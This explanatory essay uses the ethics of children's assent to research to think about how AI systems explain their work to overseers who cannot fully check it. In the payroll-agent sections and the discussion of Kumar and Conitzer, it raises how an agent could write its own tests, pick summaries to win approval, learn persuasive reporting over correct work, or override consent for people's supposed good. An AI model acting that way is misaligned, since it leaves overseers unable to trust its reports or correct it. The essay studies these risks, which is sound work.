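# What children's assent to research teaches about explaining AI decisions to people who cannot fully check them

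## What assent is, and why it bears on human oversight of AI

Assent is a child's agreement to take part in research. Before enrolling a child in a study, such as a trial of a new medicine, researchers ask a parent for permission. They also ask the child, if she is old enough to follow the conversation. A ten-year-old cannot fully judge the study, and nobody expects her to know whether a dose is safe or the trial's design is sound. For about fifty years, doctors, lawyers, philosophers and psychologists have argued about what researchers should tell children and how much a child's answer should count.

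People who supervise AI systems now face a similar problem. They have to approve an AI's work when they cannot tell by looking at it whether it is right. The practice of assent may offer some ideas about how the AI should explain itself and what kind of agreement it should seek.

### Consent, permission, assent and dissent

Spriggs (2023), in *Children and bioethics*, adopts a standard definition of consent from medical ethics, in which a competent person receives a thorough disclosure, understands it and voluntarily agrees. An adult who consents in this way authorises the research, which gives the researcher a justification to go ahead. Children usually do not meet the competence requirement. Competence, also called decision-making capacity, is the ability to understand, appreciate, reason about and express a particular choice.

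So a parent or guardian decides whether the child may take part, and their authorisation is called parental permission. Many people call it "consent" or "proxy consent", but the Institute of Medicine's *Ethical Conduct of Clinical Research Involving Children* (2004) considers those labels misleading, because a parent can consent only for herself. Parents are asked for the sake of the child's welfare, since they generally know their child's interests better than anyone else does and care more about them. Spriggs adds that their permission also acts as a check on the power of whoever is asking.

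Assent is the child's own affirmative agreement, which is more than a failure to object. It does not have to meet the standards of adult consent, and according to Spriggs, it should not be relied on to protect the child, because parental permission does that. Researchers seek assent out of respect for a person who is about to have something done to her and can have some say in it, even if she cannot make the final decision.

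Dissent is a child's refusal or objection, in words or behaviour, before or during a study. It requires less understanding than assent, and perhaps none. A child who pulls her arm away from a needle has objected, whether or not she understood the explanation.

*Helping Them Decide* (Weisleder, 2020), a review of ways to help children through the assent process, found that the word "assent" still has no agreed definition. Some authors use it for the moment of agreement, others for everything that leads up to it. The ethicist Bartholome, whose account Weisleder summarises, listed four elements: the child understands her condition as far as her development allows, someone tells her what the intervention will involve, someone assesses what she has understood and what is influencing her, and someone asks whether she is willing. If assent is only the moment of agreement, a researcher has it as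 soon as the child nods. On Bartholome's account, a nod is not yet assent if the child has misunderstood the study or is afraid of disappointing her doctor. Weisleder notes that little empirical evidence supports using Bartholome's list, so the case for it rests mostly on argument.

### Where assent came from

The modern American practice goes back to *Research Involving Children* (1977), a report by the National Commission for the Protection of Human Subjects. Congress had created the commission in 1974 and told it, among other things, to identify the requirements for informed consent by children, even though children cannot give informed consent.

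The commission decided against keeping children out of research altogether, because some diseases occur only in childhood and results from adults do not carry over reliably to a growing body. Doctors were also treating children with routine methods that nobody had properly tested, some of which turned out to do harm. This was still a problem more than four decades later, when Weisleder wrote that over half of the drugs prescribed to minors had not been tested in their age group.

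The commission therefore needed a way to enrol people who could not consent. It used "permission" for what one person may grant on behalf of another, and "assent" for a child's own agreement, to distinguish it from legally valid consent. It judged that children of seven or older can generally understand a study's procedures and general purpose and say what they want, and it recommended that researchers obtain assent from that age.

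In April 1979 the same commission published its general principles as the Belmont Report, which the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) keeps online as *Read the Belmont Report*. Its principle of respect for persons matters most here. That principle has two requirements, which can conflict: to treat people as able to run their own lives, and to protect those who are not fully able to. The commissioners wanted researchers to meet both for children, by letting a child choose as far as she is able and also seeking permission from someone who can protect her from harm.

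The Belmont Report also places duties on the person explaining the research. Investigators must fit the explanation to the listener's capacities and check whether she has understood it, and the duty to check grows as the risks become more serious. They may never withhold information about risks to win cooperation. The commissioners recognized that even adults might not always reach full understanding. They suggested the standard of a "reasonable volunteer", who can decide whether to join while knowing that the procedure is unnecessary for her care and that perhaps nobody fully understands it. They also conceded that no one can draw a precise line between fair persuasion and undue influence.

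Federal regulators issued a legal definition of assent in March 1983. The eCFR's *§ 46.402 Definitions*, still in force in July 2026, defines it as "a child's affirmative agreement to participate in research", and silence does not count. The regulators did not adopt the commission's fixed age of seven. Ethics committees instead consider the age, maturity and psychological state of the children concerned. In the experience of the Institute of Medicine's committee, though, most ethics committees ask for assent from the age of six or seven.

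### A ten-year-old and an asthma trial

In a hypothetical case, a ten-year-old girl has asthma, and her hospital is running a trial of a new drug. Every child in the trial keeps using their usual inhaler. Half of them, chosen at random, also take the new drug, and the other half take a placebo, a dummy version of it. Each child also gives several extra blood samples, which the researchers want for studying the drug but which the girl's own treatment doesn't require.

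Before anyone approaches the family, an independent ethics committee, called an institutional review board in the United States, reviews the study. It asks whether the science is sound, whether the study needs children and whether the researchers have kept the risks down. The FDA's *Ethical Considerations for Clinical Investigations of Medical Products Involving Children* (2022), draft guidance from the US medicines regulator, also recommends that committees separately judge every procedure that serves only the research.

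In the girl's case, the committee would judge the drug and the extra blood draws separately. The drug offers a prospect of direct benefit, meaning a realistic chance that taking part will help her. The committee can therefore accept a fair amount of risk from it, provided the likely benefit justifies the risk and the balance is at least as good as that of the available alternatives. The extra blood draws don't benefit her, so the FDA ordinarily allows them at most a slight increase over minimal risk, which is the level of risk that healthy children meet in daily life or at a routine check-up. A single blood draw may count as minimal risk in the FDA's view, though an experimental drug is unlikely to. The committee would have to judge the risk of several draws. It might also suggest, as the commission did in 1977, that the researchers use blood that doctors are already drawing for diagnosis.

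A child who receives the placebo has no prospect of direct benefit from it, so the committee has to check separately that those children face very little risk. The girl could not do any of this analysis, and most parents could not either.

If the committee approves, the researchers give the parents the information an adult volunteer would get: the purpose of the study, the procedures, the risks, the alternatives and the right to withdraw. The parents know things that the committee does not, for instance that their daughter faints at the sight of blood. But they may also be subject to the therapeutic misconception, the belief that the purpose of a study is to treat the people in it. In this trial, the researchers assign the new drug at random, regardless of what the girl's doctor thinks would suit her. The commission also saw a problem when the researcher is the family's own doctor, because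 the parents may feel obliged to agree.

The girl usually decides last. As the Institute of Medicine's committee described the sequence, she decides whether the study, as she understands it, is something she wants to do. She can draw on what she already knows. She has had blood taken before and knows what it feels like, and she can weigh four afternoons at the hospital against four afternoons of swimming. Where a procedure carried more than minimal risk and no direct benefit, the commission wanted the experience to resemble what children with the condition already go through, partly so that a child could decide on the basis of something familiar. She cannot judge whether the dose is right, and depends on the review committee and her parents for that. If she says no, her refusal normally stands, unless the study offers important treatment that she can't get outside it.

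### A finance officer and a payroll system

In a second invented case, a company maintains its payroll system with an AI agent, a program that carries out multi-step tasks on its own. The agent reports that the system miscalculates overtime for employees who move from full-time to part-time work mid-month. It has rewritten the calculation in several hundred lines of code. The change needs approval before it takes effect, and wages go out on Friday. A finance officer who knows the overtime rules thoroughly but cannot read code sees a one-paragraph summary, a note that the tests passed, and buttons to approve or reject the change.

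The officer is an overseer, meaning a person, or a weaker AI standing in for one, who must approve, reject or correct an AI's work. She can check one employee's new pay by hand, compare the total wage bill before and after the change, and ask whether the company can restore the old version if something goes wrong. But she cannot establish that the new code does nothing else, or that the tests cover the unusual cases. The capability gap is the difference between what the explainer can work out and what the person asked to agree can check. It concerns a particular decision, and the officer may well know far more than the agent about the company and its staff.

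The general problem of how to supervise AI systems on tasks that the overseer cannot judge unaided is called scalable oversight. Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, wanted supervision that stays reliable after AI systems reach and pass human ability. They compared future overseers to non-experts who can consult a capable but untrustworthy AI and plenty of other tools, but have no straightforward way to be certain that any of their decisions are correct. A specialist could help the finance officer by reading the code, but Bowman and colleagues wanted techniques that work without a specialist, because there may be nobody who knows enough to check the most capable systems.

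In 2022 they were writing mainly about systems that did not yet exist. Three years later, in *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) compared people with an AI on a fairly ordinary job, checking whether sentences written by an AI were accurate. Across 1,918 sentences, the AI checker was right 87.7 percent of the time, and individual people averaged 75.1 percent. But on the 280 sentences where the AI was least confident, the majority verdict of the human checkers was right 71.3 percent of the time, compared with 60.5 percent for the AI. An overseer who is less accurate overall can still be the better judge of particular cases, but she needs some way to know which ones.

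Jain and colleagues, most of them at Google DeepMind, prefer the name "amplified oversight", because "scalable" can also suggest just handling a large number of outputs. They also explain that a mistaken approval can do damage beyond the case at hand, because developers train AI systems on human judgements. When people can no longer evaluate the work, their feedback may reward whatever looks good. If developers trained the agent on the payroll officer's approvals, and she approved changes because the summaries read well, the agent could learn to write better summaries without getting any better at payroll.

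### The question and the status of the comparison

In both cases someone who knows more asks someone who knows less to agree to something. What should the more capable party say when a complete account would be useless to the listener and any shorter one leaves out things the listener might have cared about? Should it ask the listener to agree to the whole proposal, or only to the parts the listener can judge? What value does the answer have? The girl's yes does not make the drug safer, and the officer's click does not make the wages correct, so each must have some other value or be backed by other safeguards.

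Applying an answer about the girl to the officer is an inference, because no published study appears to apply research on children's assent directly to the oversight of AI. For example, the American rule that silence is not assent suggests that a payroll change should not go live just because the officer let a deadline pass, but it does not show that companies which follow such a rule make fewer mistakes. The two cases also differ in ways that could make the comparison misleading. The most important is that the officer has authority over the agent, while the girl has very little over her doctors. The following sections cover each kind of evidence in turn: philosophical arguments, written rules, tests, trials, experiments, formal models, and what happens in clinics and workplaces.

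## Philosophical arguments about asking someone who cannot decide

Most people who write about research with children think that researchers should ask the child, but they disagree about why. The reason is not obvious if, for example, a ten-year-old isn't competent to decide about a drug trial. Her parents have the authority to enrol her, and an ethics committee has already judged the risks. Her agreement adds nothing to her parents' authority, and she may refuse because she has misunderstood something.

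The reason for asking a child affects how a researcher should ask. To find out what she is afraid of, the researcher should ask about needles and missed school. To teach her to make decisions, the researcher should let her work through the options, including the bad ones. To get her permission, the researcher has to be ready to send her home if she says no.

### What asking is for

Sibley, Pollard and colleagues (2016) thought the guidelines on assent were unclear because nobody had settled what assent was for. In *Developing a new justification for assent*, they used "assent" to mean the whole process of involving a child, whatever she says. They examined three common justifications for it and rejected all of them.

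One argument for asking children appeals to their rights. Children mature at different speeds, so any age limit will deny some of them a freedom they could use well. Sibley and colleagues replied that age limits roughly track competence, and that any workable policy will misjudge some individuals. In any case, a competent child should be giving consent, so the argument gives no reason to ask children who aren't competent. A right to be heard without a right to decide would need its own justification. The UN Convention on the Rights of the Child grants children a say in decisions that affect them, but citing a treaty doesn't explain why they should have one.

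On another view, the child's answer is evidence of what is good for her. Sibley and colleagues objected that concern for a child's interests is why adults make such decisions for her. Some theorists tell parents to choose what the child's adult self will endorse, but nobody knows what that adult will think, and the parents' choices help shape who she becomes.

This rejection seems too quick. A girl who is terrified of needles will have a worse time in a trial than one who isn't, and she may be the only person who knows she is afraid. Drawing on their own work with trials in Africa and Asia, Cheah and Parker (2014) pointed out in *Consent and assent in paediatric research in low-income settings* that a child may be worried about injections or missing school without her parent knowing. They also expected that a child who is comfortable with a study would be more likely to take the medicine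 and report side effects. Parents need this information even if they keep the final say.

Sibley and colleagues took respect for the child's developing autonomy most seriously as a justification for seeking assent. If an adult's autonomous decisions deserve full respect, perhaps a partly autonomous child's decisions deserve partial respect. They objected that a child's particular choice is either autonomous, in which case researchers should seek her consent, or not autonomous, in which case respect for autonomy gives them no reason to follow it. They couldn't see what "partial respect" would mean when the parents can overrule her anyway.

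The dilemma arises only if respect is all or nothing, and in ordinary life it often isn't. A couple deciding where to live can give real weight to their daughter's wish to stay near her friends and still move. Spriggs describes an account by Navin and Wasserman in which a child's preferences about treatment always carry some moral weight. Even when adults are right to override those preferences, something of value is lost, and the adults owe the child an apology or an expression of regret.

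Sibley and colleagues instead offered a justification with two parts. The first is that people learn to make decisions by making them, and a child can practise on this one while adults protect her from her mistakes. But teaching her to decide is mainly her parents' job, so on this reasoning the researcher should help in whatever way suits them, and leave the child out if they think she isn't ready. Sibley and colleagues thought this was incomplete. A researcher may feel that a child should have a part in the decision even when her parents disagree, and they took this feeling as a sign that he owes something to the child herself.

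The second part is her moral worth, which is the basis for what he owes her. She matters in her own right, whether or not she is autonomous, and one way to respect that is to talk to her about what will happen to her. The duty doesn't depend on her abilities, though they affect how the conversation should go.

Both parts have weak points. Spriggs finds it odd to treat experimental procedures that a child doesn't need as a chance for the child to practise making decisions, when she could practise somewhere less fraught. The example of the disagreeing parents shows only that researchers feel a duty to the child, and someone who doubted the duty could say the feeling was mistaken.

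Sibley and colleagues conclude from the child's moral worth that assent is valuable because the researcher asked for her views, not because of the answer she gave. Taken literally, this implies that nothing of value is missing if the asthma researchers ask the girl what she thinks and listen patiently, but would enrol her whatever she said. Yet she would have good reason to feel cheated if she found out. *Anything Goes?* (Birchley, 2023), a review of how people justify assent, cites a suggestion that pretending to consult someone may do more damage than not consulting them at all. Sibley and colleagues accept that a child may become disillusioned if she thinks adults aren't following her decisions, but they blame this on adults asking badly. Asking well, though, surely depends partly on whether her answer can change anything.

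They also cite studies in which children felt distressed and angry when adults left them out of decisions about their treatment, and less anxious when adults included them. As they report it, this evidence doesn't separate the effect of being asked from the effect of having some influence. A good experience also doesn't mean that the asking went well. *Children's participation in assent to paediatric oncology research* describes families who found taking part in research meaningful, even though the children's understanding and involvement were sometimes limited.

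A more defensible version of the claim would be that asking is worthwhile whatever the child answers, as long as her answer could affect what happens, even if it doesn't decide the outcome. For example, if she says she'd miss swimming, the researchers can move her appointments to another day.

The claim is hardest to defend when a child flatly refuses. Sibley and colleagues say that any reason to respect her refusal must come from her moral worth, since she isn't autonomous. But they can imagine cases in which her parents are so committed to the research that the adults should keep trying to persuade her. They require the adults to keep her moral worth in mind, but don't say when the adults should stop.

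### Autonomy as something adults can support

In *Why children's research assent matters*, Norberg Wieslander, Godskesen and colleagues (2026) made autonomy central again to the case for assent. They wrote mainly about children aged seven to fourteen with cancer, whose doctors may also be the researchers. They distinguished three ways of thinking about a child's autonomy.

Whatever her capacity, a child has a right to be protected from undue influence and to have her wishes taken seriously. This includes a right to stay out of the decision. She may prefer to let her parents choose, and researchers should accept that, provided it is her own preference and not the result of adults leaving her out.

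As a value, autonomy is something adults should actively promote. They can explain the study in stages, repeat the main points, ask the child to put them in her own words (teach-back), and keep talking to her after the study has begun. Norberg Wieslander and colleagues want researchers to presume that every school-aged child has some capacity, and to assess it to work out how to involve her rather than whether to. Sibley and colleagues had asked whether a child's choice was autonomous and what followed from the answer. In this approach, the question is what adults could do to make the choice more autonomous.

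Autonomy is also relational, because children often discover what they want by talking to people they trust. Adults can act as "scaffolding", a term borrowed from Wilkinson and Levy, by helping a child understand the options and say what matters to her. These relationships can also constrain her. She may agree because her parents hope she will, and the whole family may ask fewer questions because they trust the doctors.

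Norberg Wieslander and colleagues object to the common view that a child needs little capacity to make a low-risk decision but much more to make a dangerous one. They say this excludes children from the decisions that matter most to them. They argue that a child who has relapsed or has a poor prognosis should participate more and have more authority, and add that parents often want the child's preference to be decisive in such cases.

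The argument is convincing as a case for letting a child participate, since she has more reason to want a say when more is going to happen to her. It is less convincing as a case for giving her authority over the decision, because high stakes also make her mistakes more harmful. The example of a poor prognosis may be persuasive for a different reason. Whether to spend her last months on an experimental treatment depends largely on how she wants to live, and she knows things about that which nobody else does. A choice between two doses could be just as dangerous, but she would have no special knowledge of which one is better.

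They also seem undecided about refusal. They say it might be justified to override a child who turns down a study meant to preserve her cognitive function, because her refusal could damage her ability to make decisions later. Elsewhere they say researchers should always respect a child's dissent.

### The charge that assent is incoherent

The paediatric intensivist Paul Baines argued against requiring children's assent to research at all in a 2011 article whose title called assent "incoherent and wrong". According to a commentary, *Dissent about assent in paediatric research*, he found the existing descriptions of assent inadequate and contradictory, and saw no clear rationale for it in the guidelines.

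Cheah and Parker made a similar complaint. Guidelines variously define assent as "acquiescence", "knowing agreement", "active agreement" and "affirmative agreement". A child can acquiesce in something she doesn't understand at all, while knowing agreement sounds a lot like consent. It is unclear how researchers who have judged a child unable to consent can also judge her able to give affirmative agreement. Cheah and Parker saw another contradiction in the child's power to refuse. If her refusal can overrule her parents' consent, then her parents weren't really consenting, yet she can't overrule their refusal when she wants to join.

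The contradiction about refusal is the easier one to resolve. Some bank accounts require two signatures for a withdrawal, so either holder can block a payment but neither can make one alone. Neither signature is meaningless just because the other is also required. Parental permission can likewise be necessary without being sufficient. The comparison doesn't explain why a ten-year-old's agreement should be required too.

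The usual reply to the other contradiction is to change what assent means. Cheah and Parker want competent children to consent for themselves. They would judge competence by the particular decision and by what children in that place normally decide. One of their studies in Bangladesh followed up teenagers who had severe malaria as small children. Some of the girls were married with children of their own, but local rules still required a parent's consent and the girl's assent. If a child isn't competent, Cheah and Parker would have researchers inform her, encourage questions and treat her with respect, without asking for her agreement or signature.

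Sibley, Sheehan and Pollard gave Baines a similar answer in *Assent is not consent*, defending assent as a proper way to engage with a child about research. The Nuffield Council on Bioethics' *Children and clinical research* (2015) also treats assent as real involvement, which may begin as young as three and is separate from making the final decision.

The problem with this reply is that if assent is just involvement, a girl who listened, asked questions and said no has gone through it as fully as one who said yes. Someone who read in her file that the researchers had completed the assent process wouldn't know whether she wanted to take part. *Personalized assent for pediatric biobanks* avoids this problem by separating the procedure from the child's affirmative agreement. It also urges extreme caution when a child stays silent, since she may be intimidated or may not have understood.

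Kantin and Wendler suggested another solution in *Giving Children a Say without Giving Them a Choice* (2015). For research that doesn't benefit the child, they proposed seeking affirmation of her non-dissent, meaning that she confirms she doesn't object. She can do this without claiming to have weighed up the study, but she has to respond, so silence isn't enough. A shy child may still say "I don't mind" when she does, so the researcher has to make it easy for her to object.

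Birchley thinks people disagree about what assent is for, which is a more basic problem than how to define it. He found people defending it as a form of autonomy, education, a way to prevent harm, a check on families, and a means of getting research done that helps children as a group. These purposes call for different rules. If assent is about autonomy, the child needs to understand a good deal. If it is only education, adults can safely ask her only when her answer doesn't matter. If it is meant to get more research done, even a poorly informed yes may be good enough. Anyone who asks for assent can avoid much of the confusion by saying which purpose it serves.

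### Why a refusal needs less understanding

Many writers think that if two children know equally little about a study, and one agrees to take part while the other refuses, the refusal should count for more.

Wendler's *Assent in paediatric research* (2006) gives different reasons for seeking a child's agreement and for respecting a refusal. Researchers should seek agreement because people who can make their own decisions should be allowed to make them. This reason applies only to children who can understand the research, which he thought most could do by about fourteen. Researchers should respect a refusal because children need protection from harm, and a distressed four-year-old needs it as much as a teenager does. He therefore thought researchers should respect any child's sustained dissent, even in trials where he was willing to waive assent because they offer important treatment unavailable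 elsewhere.

Waligora, Różyńska and Piasecki (2015), in *Child's objection to non-beneficial research*, found two models of objection in the international rules. On the capacity-based model, a refusal counts only if the child has the understanding needed for meaningful assent. On the distress-based model, the child only has to form a preference and communicate it, without words if necessary. Adults still have to interpret the child's behaviour, and parents can usually do this best. Infants cry for many reasons, and an older child may be upset about something unrelated to the research that adults could fix.

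Waligora and colleagues defended the distress-based model for research that offers the child no direct benefit. They argued that joining such research is supererogatory, meaning that it is good to do but beyond anyone's duty. They imagined a researcher inviting a 31-year-old woman to give a nasal swab. She can refuse without hearing what the study is about or giving a reason, because she has no obligation to take part. If researchers accept her uninformed refusal, Waligora and colleagues saw no grounds for rejecting a child's. In the asthma trial, their argument would protect the girl's refusal of the extra blood draws. It wouldn't settle whether she can refuse the drug, because the drug might help her.

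The comparison is incomplete. Researchers accept the woman's refusal because the decision is hers, but whether this decision belongs to the child is what is in dispute. Parents make their children do plenty of good things that nobody is obliged to do, such as singing carols at a care home. Wendler's appeal to harm partly fills this gap, as does the difference in the consequences of a mistake. A girl who wrongly refuses an unnecessary blood test is no worse off than before, while one who wrongly agrees gets a needle in her arm that she didn't want. This reasoning is much weaker when refusing is itself dangerous.

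### Whether valid consent requires understanding

Adults also agree to things they don't understand. In *Informed Consent, Disclosure, and Understanding* (2020), Dougherty asks when this makes their consent invalid. For Dougherty, valid consent releases someone from a duty, as a patient's consent releases a surgeon from the duty not to cut her open.

Philosophers had given three answers about what a patient must be told and must understand. Some thought the patient must understand the procedure's purpose, risks, benefits and alternatives, wherever she learned about them. Others thought the doctor must disclose all this and the patient must understand it. A third group required full disclosure but thought the patient need only understand basic facts about the procedure, such as that it involves an injection.

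Dougherty argues that disclosure and understanding matter for different reasons. Whoever asks for consent has a duty to put the other person in a good position to decide. If a surgeon doesn't tell a man that an operation will make him sterile, and the man would have refused it had he known, the surgeon can't use the man's signature as a defence. The duty covers only what the asker can reasonably be expected to know and do. A researcher who gave a patient radium in 1900, with no way of knowing that its radioactivity was dangerous, did not breach the duty, but one who kept quiet about the danger in 2000 did.

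Once the person asking has explained properly, the listener can take responsibility for some of what she doesn't know. For example, she may decide not to read the information sheet, or she may try and fail to understand a side effect but go ahead knowing roughly how likely and how bad it is.

But proper disclosure isn't always enough. Dougherty imagines a refugee trapped in a shelter hit by mortar fire, and a medic who doesn't speak the refugee's language. Moving the refugee now carries a 50 percent risk of paralysis. Engineers could do it safely later, but the shelter has a 10 percent chance of collapsing first and killing the refugee. The medic could also prop up the building with a beam, which would crush the refugee's foot. The medic can explain only the first option, by gesture, and the refugee gives a thumbs-up.

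The medic has done everything possible, but Dougherty holds that the thumbs-up is not valid consent, because the refugee doesn't know about the risk of paralysis or the alternatives. The medic has to act on the refugee's best interests instead. An uninformed thumbs-down might still make moving the refugee harder to justify, but it need not be decisive, because refusing is dangerous here. The example also suggests that if a child can't grasp the main risks and alternatives, even a perfect leaflet won't turn her yes into authorisation.

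Dougherty also supports disclosure as a way to hold powerful people to account. Researchers should declare who funds a study even if participants don't understand the declaration, partly because doing so helps protect participants from malpractice and build public trust.

### What each view would imply for the payroll change

Applying these views to the finance officer is again an inference. The claim that the value lies in the asking fits her case poorly, because an approval screen would satisfy it even if the new payroll code went live whichever button she pressed. The educational argument is more useful, since the company could let her try the change on a copy of last month's payroll, where her mistakes would not affect anyone's wages.

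Norberg Wieslander and colleagues' view implies that the company should not treat the size or difficulty of the change as a reason to bypass the officer. The agent should explain the change in stages and ask her to say in her own words what will happen to someone who goes part-time mid-month. She should also be free to pass the decision to a specialist if she chooses.

On Baines's view, the company should drop the approval step if nobody can say what it is for. Cheah and Parker's view would divide the step in two. The officer should approve or reject the new overtime figures herself, because she is competent to judge whether they follow the rules. The company should keep her informed about the code, which she isn't competent to judge, and get someone else to authorise it. Kantin and Wendler's proposal would give her a button labelled "I have no objection". That would be a more accurate record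 of what she knows, but the company would still need someone else to authorise the code.

Under the arguments about dissent, she could stop the change without giving a technical reason. But Wendler's argument is about harm to the person who objects, and Waligora and colleagues' is about acts that nobody has a duty to perform. Paying people correctly is a duty, and if she blocks the new code, the old code will miscalculate some employees' wages on Friday. Her position is more like the medic's, because waiting also does harm. If she rejects the change, there should therefore be some other remedy, such as correcting those employees' pay by hand.

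On Dougherty's account, her approval would justify nothing if she gave it only because the agent had not told her that its tests left out the unusual cases. She would also need to understand the main risks and the alternatives, including whether the company can restore the old version. The company should keep the code and test results on file for auditors, even though she can't read them.

If the agent told the officer roughly how likely an error was and how much it might cost, she could perhaps accept that risk without understanding the code. But if the code is wrong, the employees who changed their hours lose the money, not the officer. Dougherty's principles are about people who accept risks to their own bodies or property, and she would be accepting one for other people. In this respect she is more like the parents of the girl in the asthma trial than like the girl herself.

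## Arguments about whether people facing a more capable AI resemble children

Like the girl in the asthma trial, the finance officer gets a simplified account of something she can't fully follow, but she also decides for other people, as the girl's parents do. It matters whether she is more like the girl or the parents, because researchers owe parents fuller information than they owe a child, and a parent's refusal is final, while a child's may not be.

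### The overseer as child or as parent

If the overseer is the child in this comparison, the AI is the researcher, explaining what she can follow and asking whether she is willing. If she is the parent, the AI is still the researcher, but the child is whoever will live with the result, which in the payroll case means the employees who changed their hours.

The two cases differ most in who has authority. In research, adults can keep a child out of a trial she wants to join, and can sometimes enrol her in one she has refused. In AI oversight, the less capable party should have the final say. The officer can reject the agent's change, and the agent has no right to install it anyway. Much of the practice of assent exists to protect children from adults who could go ahead without their agreement. An officer whose rejection stops the change doesn't need that protection. She is more like a parent,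 who can refuse to enrol a child in a trial without knowing any pharmacology.

The agent's superior knowledge doesn't give it a right to decide. In *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, Rost (2026) calls the inference from knowledge to authority the "expert/boss fallacy", a term borrowed from the philosopher Estlund. Rost also argues that a formal power to override a system is of little use to people who can't exercise it in practice. The officer formally has a parent's authority, but her actual position is closer to a child's if she can't tell a bad change from a good one, or if payroll would stop whenever she said no.

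Children also grow up, and the argument that a child should practise making decisions depends on this, because the practice prepares her to decide alone when she is older. The officer can learn too, but the agent's successor will probably be even further ahead of her. In October 2026 the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton called it plausible that AI would outperform people at almost all intellectual tasks within a decade, according to EconoTimes' *2024 Nobel Laureate Geoffrey Hinton Says Future AI Must Protect People* (2026). Parents don't catch up with their child's doctors either, and nobody thinks they should lose their say because of it. But a parent could learn what the doctor knows with enough years of training, and in the meantime can ask another doctor.

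Some writers reverse the family roles and treat the AI as the child. *The Possibility of Artificial Intelligence Becoming a Subject and the Alignment Problem* (2026) describes a version by Glenn, the head of the Millennium Project, in which today's narrow AI is a small child, artificial general intelligence a teenager and superintelligence an adult, with less parental control at each stage. The paper itself proposes parenting that supports autonomy from the start, with people and AI negotiating the AI's goals. The comparison correctly shows AI becoming more capable relative to people. However, parents give teenagers more freedom because they know how other teenagers turned out, and no one has yet seen an AI go through these stages.

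Experience also helps people decide how far to trust an explainer. Most researchers wish a child well but also want to fill their trial, and adults know roughly how ambition affects people. They have no such experience with AI agents. Rost notes that current methods for looking inside AI models pick out individual features without explaining decisions, so an overseer can't simply inspect the agent's aims. The girl and her parents can also rely on an ethics committee, which will already have rejected the studies that nobody should be asked to join. The officer has a note that the tests passed, and the agent may have written those tests. This difference is probably the easiest for the company to remove, if it can find someone to check the code.

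Finally, every researcher was once a child. She may have forgotten the details, but she knows roughly what it is like to dread a needle or to say yes to please an adult. An AI has never been a payroll officer with wages due in two days. It may have learned from a great deal of writing by payroll officers, and so be good at predicting what will confuse one, but the same skill would also help it get her approval.

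On most of these points the officer is more like a parent, and as with a parent, she should have access to the full information and her refusal should stand. The comparison with a child is more useful for thinking about how agreement can go wrong, because adults can so easily get a child to say yes.

### When the asker can produce the agreement

In *Consent across power differentials*, Kumar asks how people can respect the wishes of someone they have a great deal of control over. They can cause whatever they would take as a sign of her wishes, even by accident. Kumar's example is a babysitter who knows from experience what a child will notice, feel, ask for and do in different settings. The babysitter's own behaviour is part of the setting, so even the tone of an offer may determine what the child picks. This makes it hard to say how the babysitter could let the child really choose.

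Kumar deliberately leaves bad intentions aside. Advertisers and colonial rulers have their own agendas, but someone acting out of love would face the same difficulty. Physical strength, allies, speed, knowledge and intelligence can all create it. Kumar also thinks that a single round of explanation and agreement is too simple a model, because people need room to change their minds, seek redress and notice things they couldn't have anticipated. Kumar doesn't offer a solution but raises two possibilities. The only real remedy may be to shrink the difference in power and make decisions jointly, or wishes may not be solid enough to be what we should respect.

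In the payroll case, an agent that has already sent the officer two hundred changes might be able to predict that she approves whenever the summary opens with the effect on the total wage bill. A waiter who knows what a regular customer will order hasn't made the choice for him, and the agent's prediction likewise seems to be a problem only when it determines what the officer is told. If the agent chose the summary because she would approve, her approval mostly shows that the agent is good at choosing summaries, whereas it would be some evidence about the change itself had the agent been going to write the same summary however she was likely to respond. The company should therefore ask whether she would have rejected the change if it had been a bad one.

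A reader replied in the comments on Kumar's post that a stronger party who really cares about a weaker one will often, and rightly, act without their consent. For example, a babysitter should distract a baby who is heading for danger. The reader argued that the stronger party should let the weaker one choose when they understand the alternatives and want to choose. Otherwise, it may steer them towards what they would agree to if they were equally intelligent. On this view, consent matters because each of us is normally the best available judge of our own welfare, and a superintelligence that shared our aims would be a better judge.

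That is a fair account of looking after a baby, but as a rule for AI it assumes we already know that the system cares about us, which is a large part of what overseers are trying to find out. An honest agent and a dishonest one can both say "you would agree if you understood", so the claim doesn't help the listener tell them apart. Children have a protection that overseers may lack, because they grow up. A girl who hears this at ten can say at twenty that she now understands and would never have agreed, and adults who expect to answer to her have a reason to be careful. If the gap between people and AI never closes, nobody will be able to make that complaint.

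### Ants, and how wide the gap is

*What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?* describes a much wider gap than the one between adults and children. Its author, Conitzer, expects a superintelligent AI to have options that no human could have thought of. He can't give an example of one, so he writes short fictional memoirs by people who serve ants. He assumes that the ants have somehow got people to do what ants want, as ants understand it, and asks whether any version of this would go well for the ants.

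In the first memoir, people only build bridges for the colony and spear anteaters, so when ants start dying of a disease, the people don't know why. In the second, people have more freedom and take great satisfaction in killing anteaters. They breed anteaters on vast farms and release them beside the colonies. The ants could not have foreseen this, and nobody could explain it to them afterwards. In the third, people may study whatever they like in their spare time but still carry out only their old tasks. They identify the fungus killing the ants but do nothing about it, and they have more time to study as the colonies collapse.

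In the fourth memoir, people may tell the ants things but may not intervene. They eventually manage to tell them where food and predators are, though an ant that knows where a predator is can't always get away. They cannot explain infectious disease, and the ants are helpless against the fungus. Conitzer compares this to proposals for an AI that only answers questions.

In the fifth memoir, people may act only in ways that ants would recognise. They lead infected ants away from the colony but may not develop an antifungal, because it is too far from anything ants could understand, and many colonies die. The sixth allows any action that leaves the ants' most important concepts intact, above all the Ant Hill. People spread through the galaxy to keep the ants safe, while the ants stay on Earth. The ants might have liked to live on other planets in slightly different hills, but the rule doesn't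 allow for that.

The narrator of the last memoir is a junior spaceship engineer who works under the Council for the Determination of Counterfactual Ant Preferences. The Council gave up asking the ants long ago and instead studies their behaviour to work out what they would want if they understood what people understand. After some controversy, it has decided that certain ants would like to travel at close to the speed of light so that they can watch other colonies develop faster. The Council applies the reply to Kumar with good intentions and plenty of staff. Conitzer isn't sure that its question has a meaning, because ants that could comprehend such possibilities would have to be different creatures. If the Council simply gave the ants as much pleasure and as little pain as possible, it would be acting on its own view of what is good for them.

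The restrictions that doom the ants would harm the finance officer much less. An agent that could only inform her would report the overtime error and leave the repair to someone else. One that could take only actions she recognises would correct each affected payslip and show her the sum, without changing the code. Both would be slower, but the wages would be right. How much people lose by accepting only proposals they can understand depends on how often the best solution is beyond their understanding, which in turn depends on the size of the gap in capability between them and the AI.

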